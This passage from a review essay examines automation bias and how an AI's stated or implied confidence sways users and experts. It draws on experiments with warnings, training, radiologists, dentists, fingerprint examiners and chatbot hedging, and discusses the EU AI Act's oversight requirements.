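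These results also call for caution because the groups were small and Li and colleagues ran the experiments one after the other, rather than randomly assigning people to receive support or not. For the overconfident AI, the estimated effect of support on the gain in accuracy is 0.8 points, but the reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to an improvement of about 4. The first group's shortfall against the calibrated AI was 4.7 points, so support is unlikely to have removed all of it but could have removed a good part.

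A more precise message might work better. Users would learn how large a correction to make, and that the answers are still worth having, from a message such as "When this AI states 80%, it is right 70% of the time." Li and colleagues did not test such a message, but they argue more generally that designers should help users separate an AI's confidence from its ability to predict.

Experts may also respond less to such descriptions than members of the public do. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes an experiment in which general practitioners made estimates with help from an evidence-based algorithm. Their final estimates were closer to the algorithm's than to their own first ones, an unusually strong response to advice, but they still gave it less weight than it deserved. Telling them about the algorithm did not make them rely on it more, although information about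 human advisers had made a difference in earlier studies. Because the algorithm was good, the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would respond to being told that a machine was unreliable, but it is a reason not to assume that they would adjust as readily as the people identifying cities did.

### General warnings

Most AI products carry a vaguer message, such as a line saying that the system can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such messages in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. An AI's recommendation appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, all with a 60% to 40% majority of one colour. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI.

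In the first experiment, 175 university students received one of three introductions to the AI. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The last experiment also had a group that read the warning but received no recommendations.

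The table gives the share of errors on the type of picture that the AI got wrong. Some figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
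| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never saw the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that emphasising an AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages fit this, but the difference between the two wordings was far from statistically significant. The only clear difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the pictures they classified with the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence that information about the AI's reliability helped than that its wording did.

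The general warning reduced errors substantially in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, even though the message and the task were the same. Across both experiments, people were wrong on roughly 32% of these pictures without the warning and 24% with it. People who never saw the AI's recommendations were wrong on 4%. By this rough estimate, the warning prevented between a quarter and a third of the mistakes the AI caused.

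The effect that remained after the researchers removed the AI is also less certain than it looks. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning later made more mistakes than people who had never used it. Warned users did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning gave some protection. But the warned and unwarned users didn't differ significantly from each other either. The second experiment provides better evidence, because people with the warning made fewer errors than the others across the whole task.

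A warning had a good chance of working in this task. The participants knew the rule, could see the evidence, and could do the task almost perfectly alone. If they doubted a recommendation, they could check it by looking at the picture again. A radiologist who doubts a program's stated confidence of 90% may look again and still be unsure. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong recommendations even though they knew that its advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it.

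The experiments also could not show much of the harm that a warning might do, because participants rarely needed the AI's correct recommendations and so lost little by disregarding some of them. In the city experiments, where people were wrong on a third of the photographs without help, distrust was harmful. A general warning might do similar harm wherever an AI has information that its users lack.

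None of these recommendations came with a confidence figure, so the warnings tested whether people can be more careful with an AI's answers. That may be easier than discounting a percentage that seems to show how careful to be in each case. Someone who reads that AI systems make mistakes and then sees "98%" could reasonably think the warning was about other cases.

### Training and instructions against automation bias

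The most pessimistic claim about instructions comes from a review that predates most of this research. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey examined studies of how people use automated systems, including decision aids, and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They attributed the bias partly to attention, because people check other sources of information less when they have a machine to do a task.

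Studies in this field usually distinguish *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, from *commission errors*, in which a person follows a system's wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. For example, a radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the system failed to mark, and a commission error by accepting a wrong finding that the system gave with 90% confidence, despite the evidence of the scan. Telling people to discount the stated confidence should reduce commission errors.

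*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with crews of two on simulated flying tasks, under different instructions. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors, where people follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. The training may have persuaded people to check the machine's recommendations, but nothing prompted them to check when the machine missed something.

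Letting people see a machine fail may be more effective than telling them that it can. In an experiment published in 2008, 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. People who checked less were also more likely to follow false recommendations, so better checking should prevent some errors. But the direct evidence for the training is about how much people checked, and 24 participants are too few to measure a change in rare mistakes precisely.

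These findings are compatible with the review if "cannot be prevented" means cannot be eliminated, since training and instructions have reduced some errors in some experiments without removing them. The review's claim is too strong if it means that instructions have no effect. Even a partial reduction may well be worth the time for a hospital deciding whether to spend an afternoon training its radiologists.

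Showing people an AI's failures resembles the correctness feedback that let people recalibrate an AI's confidence in Li and Steyvers's experiment, and that weakened the drift in self-confidence when Li and colleagues had people predict incomes. But an instructor can show failures before the user encounters any real cases. For example, an instructor could show a radiologist twenty past scans that the program scored at 90% and that turned out to be benign. She might learn to look harder at high scores, but she would also need to see a representative sample of correct high scores. Otherwise, she could become as distrustful as the participants in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment who saw five confident errors in a row.

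People can learn from failures only if they can recognise them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. In an experiment with 105 physicians, the classification was meaningless, because 70% of patients in each category recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome for each of 60 patients immediately after deciding whether to treat them.

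The physicians generally trusted the classification and had difficulty learning from the outcomes that it was wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians failed to notice that too. No single outcome could have exposed the AI's mistake, because some patients in each group recovered and others did not. A physician would have had to treat enough patients in each group and compare the recovery rates to discover it. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether a warning would have prompted the physicians to make that comparison.

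### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, relies on human oversight to limit the risks of AI in areas such as health care. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency "automation bias". Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to decide, in any situation, to disregard or override it. For AI in medical devices, these duties do not apply before August 2027.

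Article 14 does not require anyone to show that awareness of automation bias reduces it. A provider might try to comply by giving a general warning, either in a paragraph of the manual or in a training module. Results for such warnings are mixed, and come from members of the public doing an easy task. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

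Being able to disregard an output is also less useful if it still influences people who have decided to disregard it. A radiologist can overrule a program that gives a spot a 90% chance of being malignant and record her own estimate instead. The experiments on useless advice suggest her estimate may still be somewhat higher than if she had never seen the score.

People can also know that a machine makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 81% of the participants who used the AI without a warning said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. On average, those who had noticed errors estimated it was wrong 19% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. Yet participants in this group misclassified 35% of the pictures the AI got wrong, about nine times the rate of people who never saw its recommendations.

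## Whether expertise protects against a machine's confidence

Most people in these experiments were members of the public doing a task they had just learned. A radiologist who sees a program mark a density with 90% confidence has read thousands of scans, can compare the figure with the image, and may know which harmless features the program tends to mark. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, but it could still affect experts much less.

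Expertise might help an expert keep a right answer when an AI is wrong, or stop her from becoming surer than she should be. Suppose an AI is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence. An expert is 95% sure of an answer, and a novice is 60% sure of it. The table shows how confident each should be in that answer after seeing the AI's, using the odds rule and assuming independent evidence and even prior odds.

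| Own view | AI disagrees, 90% taken at face value | AI disagrees, corrected to 70% | AI agrees, 90% taken at face value | AI agrees, corrected to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 95% sure | 68% | 89% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Novice, 60% sure | 14% | 39% | 93% | 78% |

When the AI disagrees with her, the expert keeps her answer even if she fully believes the AI's stated 90% confidence, so keeping it doesn't show that she has discounted the figure. If she does believe the figure, she becomes overconfident when the AI agrees with her. She expects to be wrong in about 6 of every 1,000 such cases but is wrong in about 22.

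### Resisting a wrong answer

In August 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study from Seoul National University Hospital on how readers of chest images use advice from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song as the study's leader, while RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* names Taehee Lee.

Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases from X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans, choosing from a list of options. They first worked alone, then in a second session with a suggested diagnosis and a written rationale from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5, which was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which was given the images themselves, was right in 27%.

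The Seoul team looked for what predicted "adequate" use of the suggestions, which presumably means accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones. Readers with more expertise in the type of imaging had about twice the odds of adequate use (odds ratio 2.06). Higher model confidence was associated with almost four times the odds (3.82), but that doesn't show that readers benefited from knowing the model's confidence. The team didn't assign confidence at random, and confident suggestions were probably right more often, which makes them easier to use well. It is unclear from either news report whether readers saw the model's confidence at all.

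Model confidence made about a fifth less difference with each step of expertise (0.79). RT Medical takes this to mean that specialists aren't impressed by emphasis. It might also mean that specialists handled the unconfident suggestions well, so confidence could make less difference.

The results for wrong suggestions are easier to interpret. Readers with more expertise had lower odds of accepting one (odds ratio 0.54), as did readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis (0.80). A better rationale raised the odds (1.71). If a reader accepts 30% of wrong suggestions, for example, one step up in the quality of the rationale would raise this to 42%, and one step up in expertise would then lower it to 28%. A specialist given a persuasive rationale may therefore be about as vulnerable as a less expert reader given a mediocre one. In one case that AuntMinnie describes, a woman had an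 unusual tumour, a solitary fibrous tumour of the lung's lining. The model suggested a synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested the effect of a displayed percentage more directly. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a risk that fitted the findings and one with a risk 33 to 80 percentage points away from the fitting one. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

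Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The table shows how often each group recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, and how much they trusted the AI's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Residents | Right next step, AI estimate right | Right next step, AI estimate wrong | Median trust in right estimates | Median trust in wrong estimates |
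|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 5 | 1 |

The advanced residents were far less likely than early-stage residents to follow a wrong estimate, with an odds ratio of 0.09. This overstates how well training protected them from the AI, because Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted a resident as following the AI whenever the two made the same mistake, including mistakes the resident would have made alone. Early-stage residents made more mistakes even when the AI was right. Comparing each group with itself allows for this, and the difference is still large. When the AI's estimate was wrong rather than right, early-stage residents' odds of choosing the wrong next step were about 4 times as high, and advanced residents' odds were about 1.2 times as high.

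The wrong estimates were also badly wrong. Someone who knows how a report describes a malignant mass can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. It would be much harder to notice that a program's 90% should be 70%, because both figures fit a suspicious mass. So the experiment is good evidence that trained readers catch an estimate that contradicts the findings, but it doesn't test whether they can correct one that is only too confident.

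Professionals don't always correct even obvious errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with only one right answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved.

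When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if the 5 had supposedly come from a colleague, and 1.59 points if it had supposedly come from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

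The AI expressed no confidence in its grade, so the teachers were responding to the label alone. The label's effect was also small compared with the error that remained under both labels. Teachers who could work out the fair grade from a checklist were still off by about half of the original three points. Some of them may have thought the five answers deserved unequal weight. That would explain part of the remaining error, but not the difference between the two labels, which the researchers assigned at random.

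Specialising within a profession may not help much either. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists advice from a language model in several formats. An LMU München press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, reports that the 101 radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often when the model listed possible diagnoses. A summary of the study, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that subspecialists reading cases in their own field showed much the same pattern as general radiologists. In the Seoul results, by contrast, expertise in the type of imaging was the best protection. The two studies defined expertise differently and gave different advice, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical.

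All of these participants knew they were in a study, but Dror and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested experts during their normal work. Fingerprint examiners use a program that searches a database and lists the most similar prints in order of similarity. This ranking is a rough form of stated confidence, since the program puts the print it rates as the most likely match at the top.

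Dror and colleagues inserted 3,680 of these lists, with 15 prints each, into the casework of 23 examiners, and varied where the matching print appeared. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list, sometimes when the true match was further down. In Stewart and Kukucka's simulated police search, members of the public chose each of three ranked faces about as often as chance would predict. In these studies, working experts were at least as sensitive to a machine's ranking as untrained people, but the tasks were too different for a real comparison.

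### Borrowing a machine's confidence

An expert who keeps her own answer may still become more confident in it because a machine agrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) measured changes in both answers and confidence. Ten radiology residents graded 223 breasts on mammograms on the five-step BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to grade suspicion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they reassessed the same images with help from a program that rated each breast as having no findings or low, medium or high suspicion.

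Across the 2,230 readings, the residents changed their category 9.7% of the time and their confidence 19.2% of the time. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3% of readings, so in 14.6% of readings they must have changed only their confidence. Confidence rose more often than it fell.

It is unclear how many of these changes the AI caused, because Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reassessed the images without it, and a second look can make people surer by itself. The residents also saw their own earlier answers, which probably made them reluctant to change a category. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because raising a category from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy, while raising one's confidence from 3 to 4 has no consequences for anyone.

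Some of the added confidence may have been justified. Two experienced radiologists had agreed on a category for every breast, and of those they considered suspicious, the residents identified 72.0% on their own and 82.3% on the second reading. But these residents had at most a year's experience in breast imaging, so the study is better evidence about trainees than about experts.

Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, compared how well six final-year dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists found early decay on X-rays of 369 tooth surfaces. Participants worked first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a program that highlighted suspected decay but gave no confidence figure.

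All three groups were more confident with the program, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank among students and general dentists, but radiologists kept a clearer difference. This is an advantage because a dentist who feels less sure when she is wrong knows which X-rays to examine again.

The radiologists became too confident despite their advantage. Their accuracy did not improve significantly with the program, and the estimated change was slightly negative, so their results did not justify the extra confidence. Their answers also moved towards the program's. The program almost never marked a healthy surface as decayed, but it missed 45% of the decayed ones. With its help, radiologists found 70% of the decayed surfaces instead of 78%, so each missed about 12 more of the 152. They also raised fewer false alarms.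 As with the mammography residents, the radiologists always worked unaided first, so the design can't separate the program's effect from that of a second reading.

In one experiment, labeling advice as coming from an AI raised specialists' confidence more than other doctors'. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) told doctors that the advice they saw came either from an AI or from a person. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis, on a seven-point scale, when the advice carried the AI label. For doctors in internal and emergency medicine, the difference was only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The advice was correct, so the extra confidence did no harm. The experiment doesn't show whether the label would raise radiologists' confidence as much if the advice were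 wrong.

In these studies people gained confidence from having an AI's help or from seeing its label. The radiologist with a 90% on her screen also sees a confidence figure, and the evidence that such figures affect experts' own confidence is weaker. In an early example, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses when an AI explained its reasoning than when it gave only a diagnosis. The certainty the AI displayed raised their average confidence only from 7.69 to 7.82.

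In another experiment, published in 2024, 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI whose stated confidence varied at random between 65% and 94%. The stated confidence had no detectable effect on how confident the doctors were in their final diagnoses. The AI's answers did seem to have a large effect, since the doctors were right 89% of the time when the AI was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of those errors may have been due to difficult X-rays.

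These doctors may have been good at disregarding the figures, or may have paid them little attention from the start. Eight X-rays are far too few to produce the slow drift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found over 40 cases.

### Why an expert might resist

An expert who rejects wrong advice may know more about the case than a novice, know the tool better, or simply trust herself more. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check how often she accepts correct advice. She should accept it at least as often as a novice would if she knows the case well, but less often if she merely trusts herself more.

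Knowledge of the case best explains the breast-imaging results. Advanced residents trusted the AI's correct estimates more than early-stage residents did, and its wrong estimates less. General distrust of the AI would have lowered trust in both. The Seoul results are consistent with this explanation, since expertise predicted good use of the suggestions overall, not only rejection of wrong ones.

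However, expertise protects people only on questions they know enough to answer. The advanced residents probably judged each estimate by comparing it with their own reading of the report. This works well for a resident who is right about 90% of the time, but when she is wrong and most needs the AI, it would lead her to distrust a correct estimate because it contradicts her mistake. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only accuracy, so they can't tell whether a resident reconsidered the case or dismissed the AI out of confidence in her own reading.

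Self-trust clearly plays a part too. In the Seoul study, more confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions, independently of expertise. In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI but were no more accurate, so experience seems to have given them more self-trust without more skill. That self-trust helps a doctor when she is more accurate than the AI, but harms her patients when she is less accurate.

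Trusting their own judgment also does little to keep experts from taking on an AI system's confidence. A radiologist who is sure of her reading has little reason to question a program that agrees with her. In the caries study, the AI swayed the specialists' answers least, but they became more confident, as everyone else did.

There is less evidence that familiarity with technology helps. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their technological skills highly, but no clear effect on the others. It also had a clear effect on teachers under 51 and on those with postgraduate degrees, while years of teaching did not detectably change its effect. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. They attribute the teachers' deference mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. But they measured this belief after the teachers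 had graded, and the teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's, so this explanation needs a better test.

The fingerprint examiners had used ranked lists in their daily work, which is different from being comfortable with computers in general. In ordinary casework, the true match is usually near the top if it is on the list, so examiners have good reason to look hardest there. Dror and colleagues moved the match without telling anyone, which made a normally useful signal misleading. The examiners' errors may therefore reflect a sensible habit they had learned when the tool worked. Familiarity with a tool would protect experts if they learned where it goes wrong, but fingerprint examiners may rarely get independent proof that a match was false.

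### What small groups and invented cases leave open

The studies of doctors and dentists involved thousands of readings but few people. The breast-imaging simulation had 300 evaluations from 20 residents, so it compared training levels with only ten people in each group. Two or three unusually careful advanced residents would noticeably change the result. The plausible range for the odds ratio is about 0.03 to 0.3. An odds ratio of 0.09 would mean the advanced residents were nearly immune, while 0.3 would still be a considerable difference but well short of that.

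The sample is even smaller for the most dangerous error, an AI rating a cancer as low risk. The advanced residents faced this 25 times in total and chose the wrong next step once, so their true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. In the caries study, Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues calculated that they had only a 40% chance of detecting an effect on the general dentists' accuracy and a 70% chance for the radiologists. The lack of a significant change in these groups is therefore weak evidence that the program left their accuracy unaffected.

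Researchers also can't assign expertise at random. Advanced residents differ from beginners in age, years of general training and whether they have completed a breast-imaging rotation, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered. A hospital that wanted to protect its beginners would need to know, because the rotation is the only one of the three it can provide earlier.

The residents' success with written cases may not carry over to images, because written cases remove much of the difficulty of reading a scan. Schultze's work on useless numbers suggests that a stated confidence of 90% could lead a radiologist to overlook signs that a spot on a real scan is harmless. The residents did not face this risk, because the report had already listed the findings for them.

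The AI's estimate was also wrong in half of the simulated cases, and GPT-4o was wrong in almost three quarters of the Seoul cases. A program good enough for a hospital to buy should fail much less often. Experts who see a glaring error every few minutes have reason to stay alert, but staying alert is harder when there is only one bad figure in a long run of good ones. The Seoul cases also came from a teaching website of the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, and RT Medical points out that such cases tend to be harder and less typical than a radiologist's daily work.

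Experiments that last one or two sessions can't show how a machine changes experts' self-confidence over months of use. Even the endoscopists who lost confidence when Roser and colleagues took away their AI had used it only during the experiment. To measure the effect of a year's use on radiologists, researchers would have to record how confident they are in their unaided readings before they start using a program that usually reports 90% confidence, then ask them again a year later with the program switched off.

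## Whether confidence carried by wording can be discounted

A hospital that distrusts the confidence percentages from a scan-reading program can hide them and still use the program's marks on the scan. But a chatbot's confidence is in the same sentences as its answer, so a radiologist who asks it about a case can't read one without the other.

Confidence expressed in words is also harder to correct than confidence expressed as a number. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person adjusts the log odds of a stated figure, but a phrase like "I'm sure" gives no figure to adjust. The user first has to learn how often the chatbot is right when it uses that phrase, and has to learn this separately for "probably" and "most likely". Still, people can learn something from words alone, as they did with the recorded advisers in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment.

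Language models convey confidence in at least four ways:

- They can state a number, such as "90% sure".
- They can hedge with words such as "I think" or "possibly", or leave the hedges out.
- They can explain an answer briefly or at length.
- They can answer at all, when they could have declined.

An answer can convey a lot of confidence without stating a number. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun, what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. It replied that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500, which it linked to her "practical and resourceful nature", but she actually drives a Toyota Aygo. The reply doesn't claim certainty, but a reader would probably take the car's model year and the remark about her character as signs that the answer is based on real information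 about the film.

### Answers without any wording

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared how people were affected by a model's answer alone and by an answer with a confidence figure. Participants answered yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. In a first experiment without AI, they were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average. In a second experiment, participants gave an answer and could then revise it. A control group revised without help, another group saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the answer and the model's confidence in it.

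The table's figures are approximate because Sun and colleagues report how much each kind of help changed the results, but not the level each group reached. The figures come from adding those changes to the 66% and 70% from the first experiment.

| What participants saw before revising | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| The AI's answer | 72–73% | 80–81% | 8 points |
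| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72–73% | 83–85% | 12 points |

The confidence figure made people surer without making them detectably more accurate. But hiding it would have removed only 3.4 of the 7.6 points of added overconfidence, because the rest came from seeing the AI's yes-or-no answer alone.

The figures were also hard to correct. For GPT-4o and o1, a fall of 10 points in stated confidence went with a fall of about 25 points in accuracy. If answers at 100% are right 83% of the time, for example, those at 90% are right only about 58% of the time. Users would then have to take 17 points off 100% but about 32 off 90%, and treat 90% as a warning that the answer may well be wrong. Participants didn't do this, and answers with 80% to 90% confidence made them more overconfident without improving their accuracy.

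The effects appeared mainly among people who had been unsure of their own answer. Those with above-median confidence became neither more accurate nor more overconfident, much like the dermatologists who mostly kept their own answers.

### Confidence that people supply themselves

A bare answer may seem confident partly because it comes from a machine. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) showed people a series of choices labelled as made by a person or a machine, and asked them to guess how confident the chooser was in each. In most of the seven experiments, the task was to pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated the choices under both labels.

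People rated a "computer algorithm" 56.8 out of 100 for confidence and a person 48.0. When the task was to pick the country with the larger or smaller population, the ratings were 63.2 for the algorithm and 59.1 for the person. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, the ratings did not differ overall, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be better at that. In another experiment, participants received advice that sometimes contradicted their own choice, and their odds of changing their minds were about four times as high when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm.

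These experiments used silent choices, so they don't test whether the same paragraph sounds surer when a reader thinks an AI wrote it, but they do suggest what would cause such an effect. Colombatto and Fleming had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both then performed equally well, but people still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). In the image tasks, the gap in rated confidence between machine and person was also largest at the start and shrank as people watched. So people seem to infer a machine's confidence from what they believe about its ability, rather than attributing it by reflex. If so, evidence that a machine is mediocre should make the answers it gives without stating its confidence seem less certain.

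### Hedges and long explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a chatbot's answer from the explanation that usually comes with it. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or trivia, and most participants knew too little to judge the academic ones for themselves.

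A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues compared them with the participants' estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was mostly missing from the explanations.

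In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their responses with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some participants saw a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some saw a short one (24 to 34 words), and some saw only the opening phrase and the answer.

Participants trusted the answers more when the phrase expressed more confidence, much as they do when a stated percentage is higher. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference probably due to chance.

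Both figures are close to guessing partly because of the design. Every question appeared with every phrase, so "I am sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Nobody told participants this, and relying on the phrases was reasonable. Relying on length is harder to defend. A person who can't check an explanation learns little from another 80 words of it, and a language model can produce them as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Detail often indicates knowledge in human speakers, so people may be applying the confidence heuristic to a source for which it works badly.

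Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings from cases where the phrases matched the models' hidden probabilities, to estimate the effect of accurate wording. In those cases, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that hedges help people judge answers when they match the model's probabilities, at least for GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, the older models in the study.

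However, better hedges did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they know a better one or can decline to answer. These participants could not decline, and they usually didn't know a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

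### Giving up on "I don't know"

In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle or the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, because a model trained on such text would probably invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time. Newer models did better, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the question about a character's car.

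In one experiment, 310 people either answered alone or could ask for the AI's answer to each question. Anyone who asked saw one of three wrong answers that the researchers had recorded in advance for that question. The table combines the results of this experiment and the others, all from participants who had no money at stake.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
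| "I don't know", blank or meaningless answers | 44% | 3% | The experiment with 310 people |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | Several experiments pooled |
| Average confidence in the answer, 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | A later experiment with 812 people |

Participants were almost as wrong as they could be about how well they were doing. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the tool was bad. Collins's objection to calling such results anchoring applies here too. Participants earned nothing by declining, and they didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Anyone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly had some reason to follow it.

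In the experiment with 812 people, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering if they had a better than even chance of being right. With the AI available, their average confidence was 73.5, and they declined only 2% of the time. Answering made sense given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the AI's answers. At the reported averages, each person with the AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for each person without it.

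Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question, as it does in many search engines. Without the payment, participants answered correctly 7% of the time and said "I don't know" 1% of the time. With it, those figures rose to 14% and 7%. Participants without AI answered correctly 27% of the time, whether or not they were paid for accuracy, and said "I don't know" 35% to 39% of the time. The payment therefore recovered about a third of the lost accuracy but less than a fifth of the lost "I don't know" answers.

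Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI changes people's willingness to rely on their own judgement, not their ability to do so. The recovery partly supports this, because a purely involuntary effect shouldn't change when people are offered 10 cents. But the participants received no feedback and weren't told that the model was unreliable on such questions, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain if they knew.

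The experiments also don't establish how much the wording contributed, because no group saw the same wrong answers with hedges, or a model that sometimes declined to answer. They show what happens when an answer is available, and a blunt "A Fiat 500" might have had the same effect as the model's fuller reply.

### Experts who looked past the scores

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that people who know their subject may pay little attention to stated confidence. They organised quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team picked two AI teammates per round from 16 systems. On the relevant questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI teammate before giving a final answer. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%.

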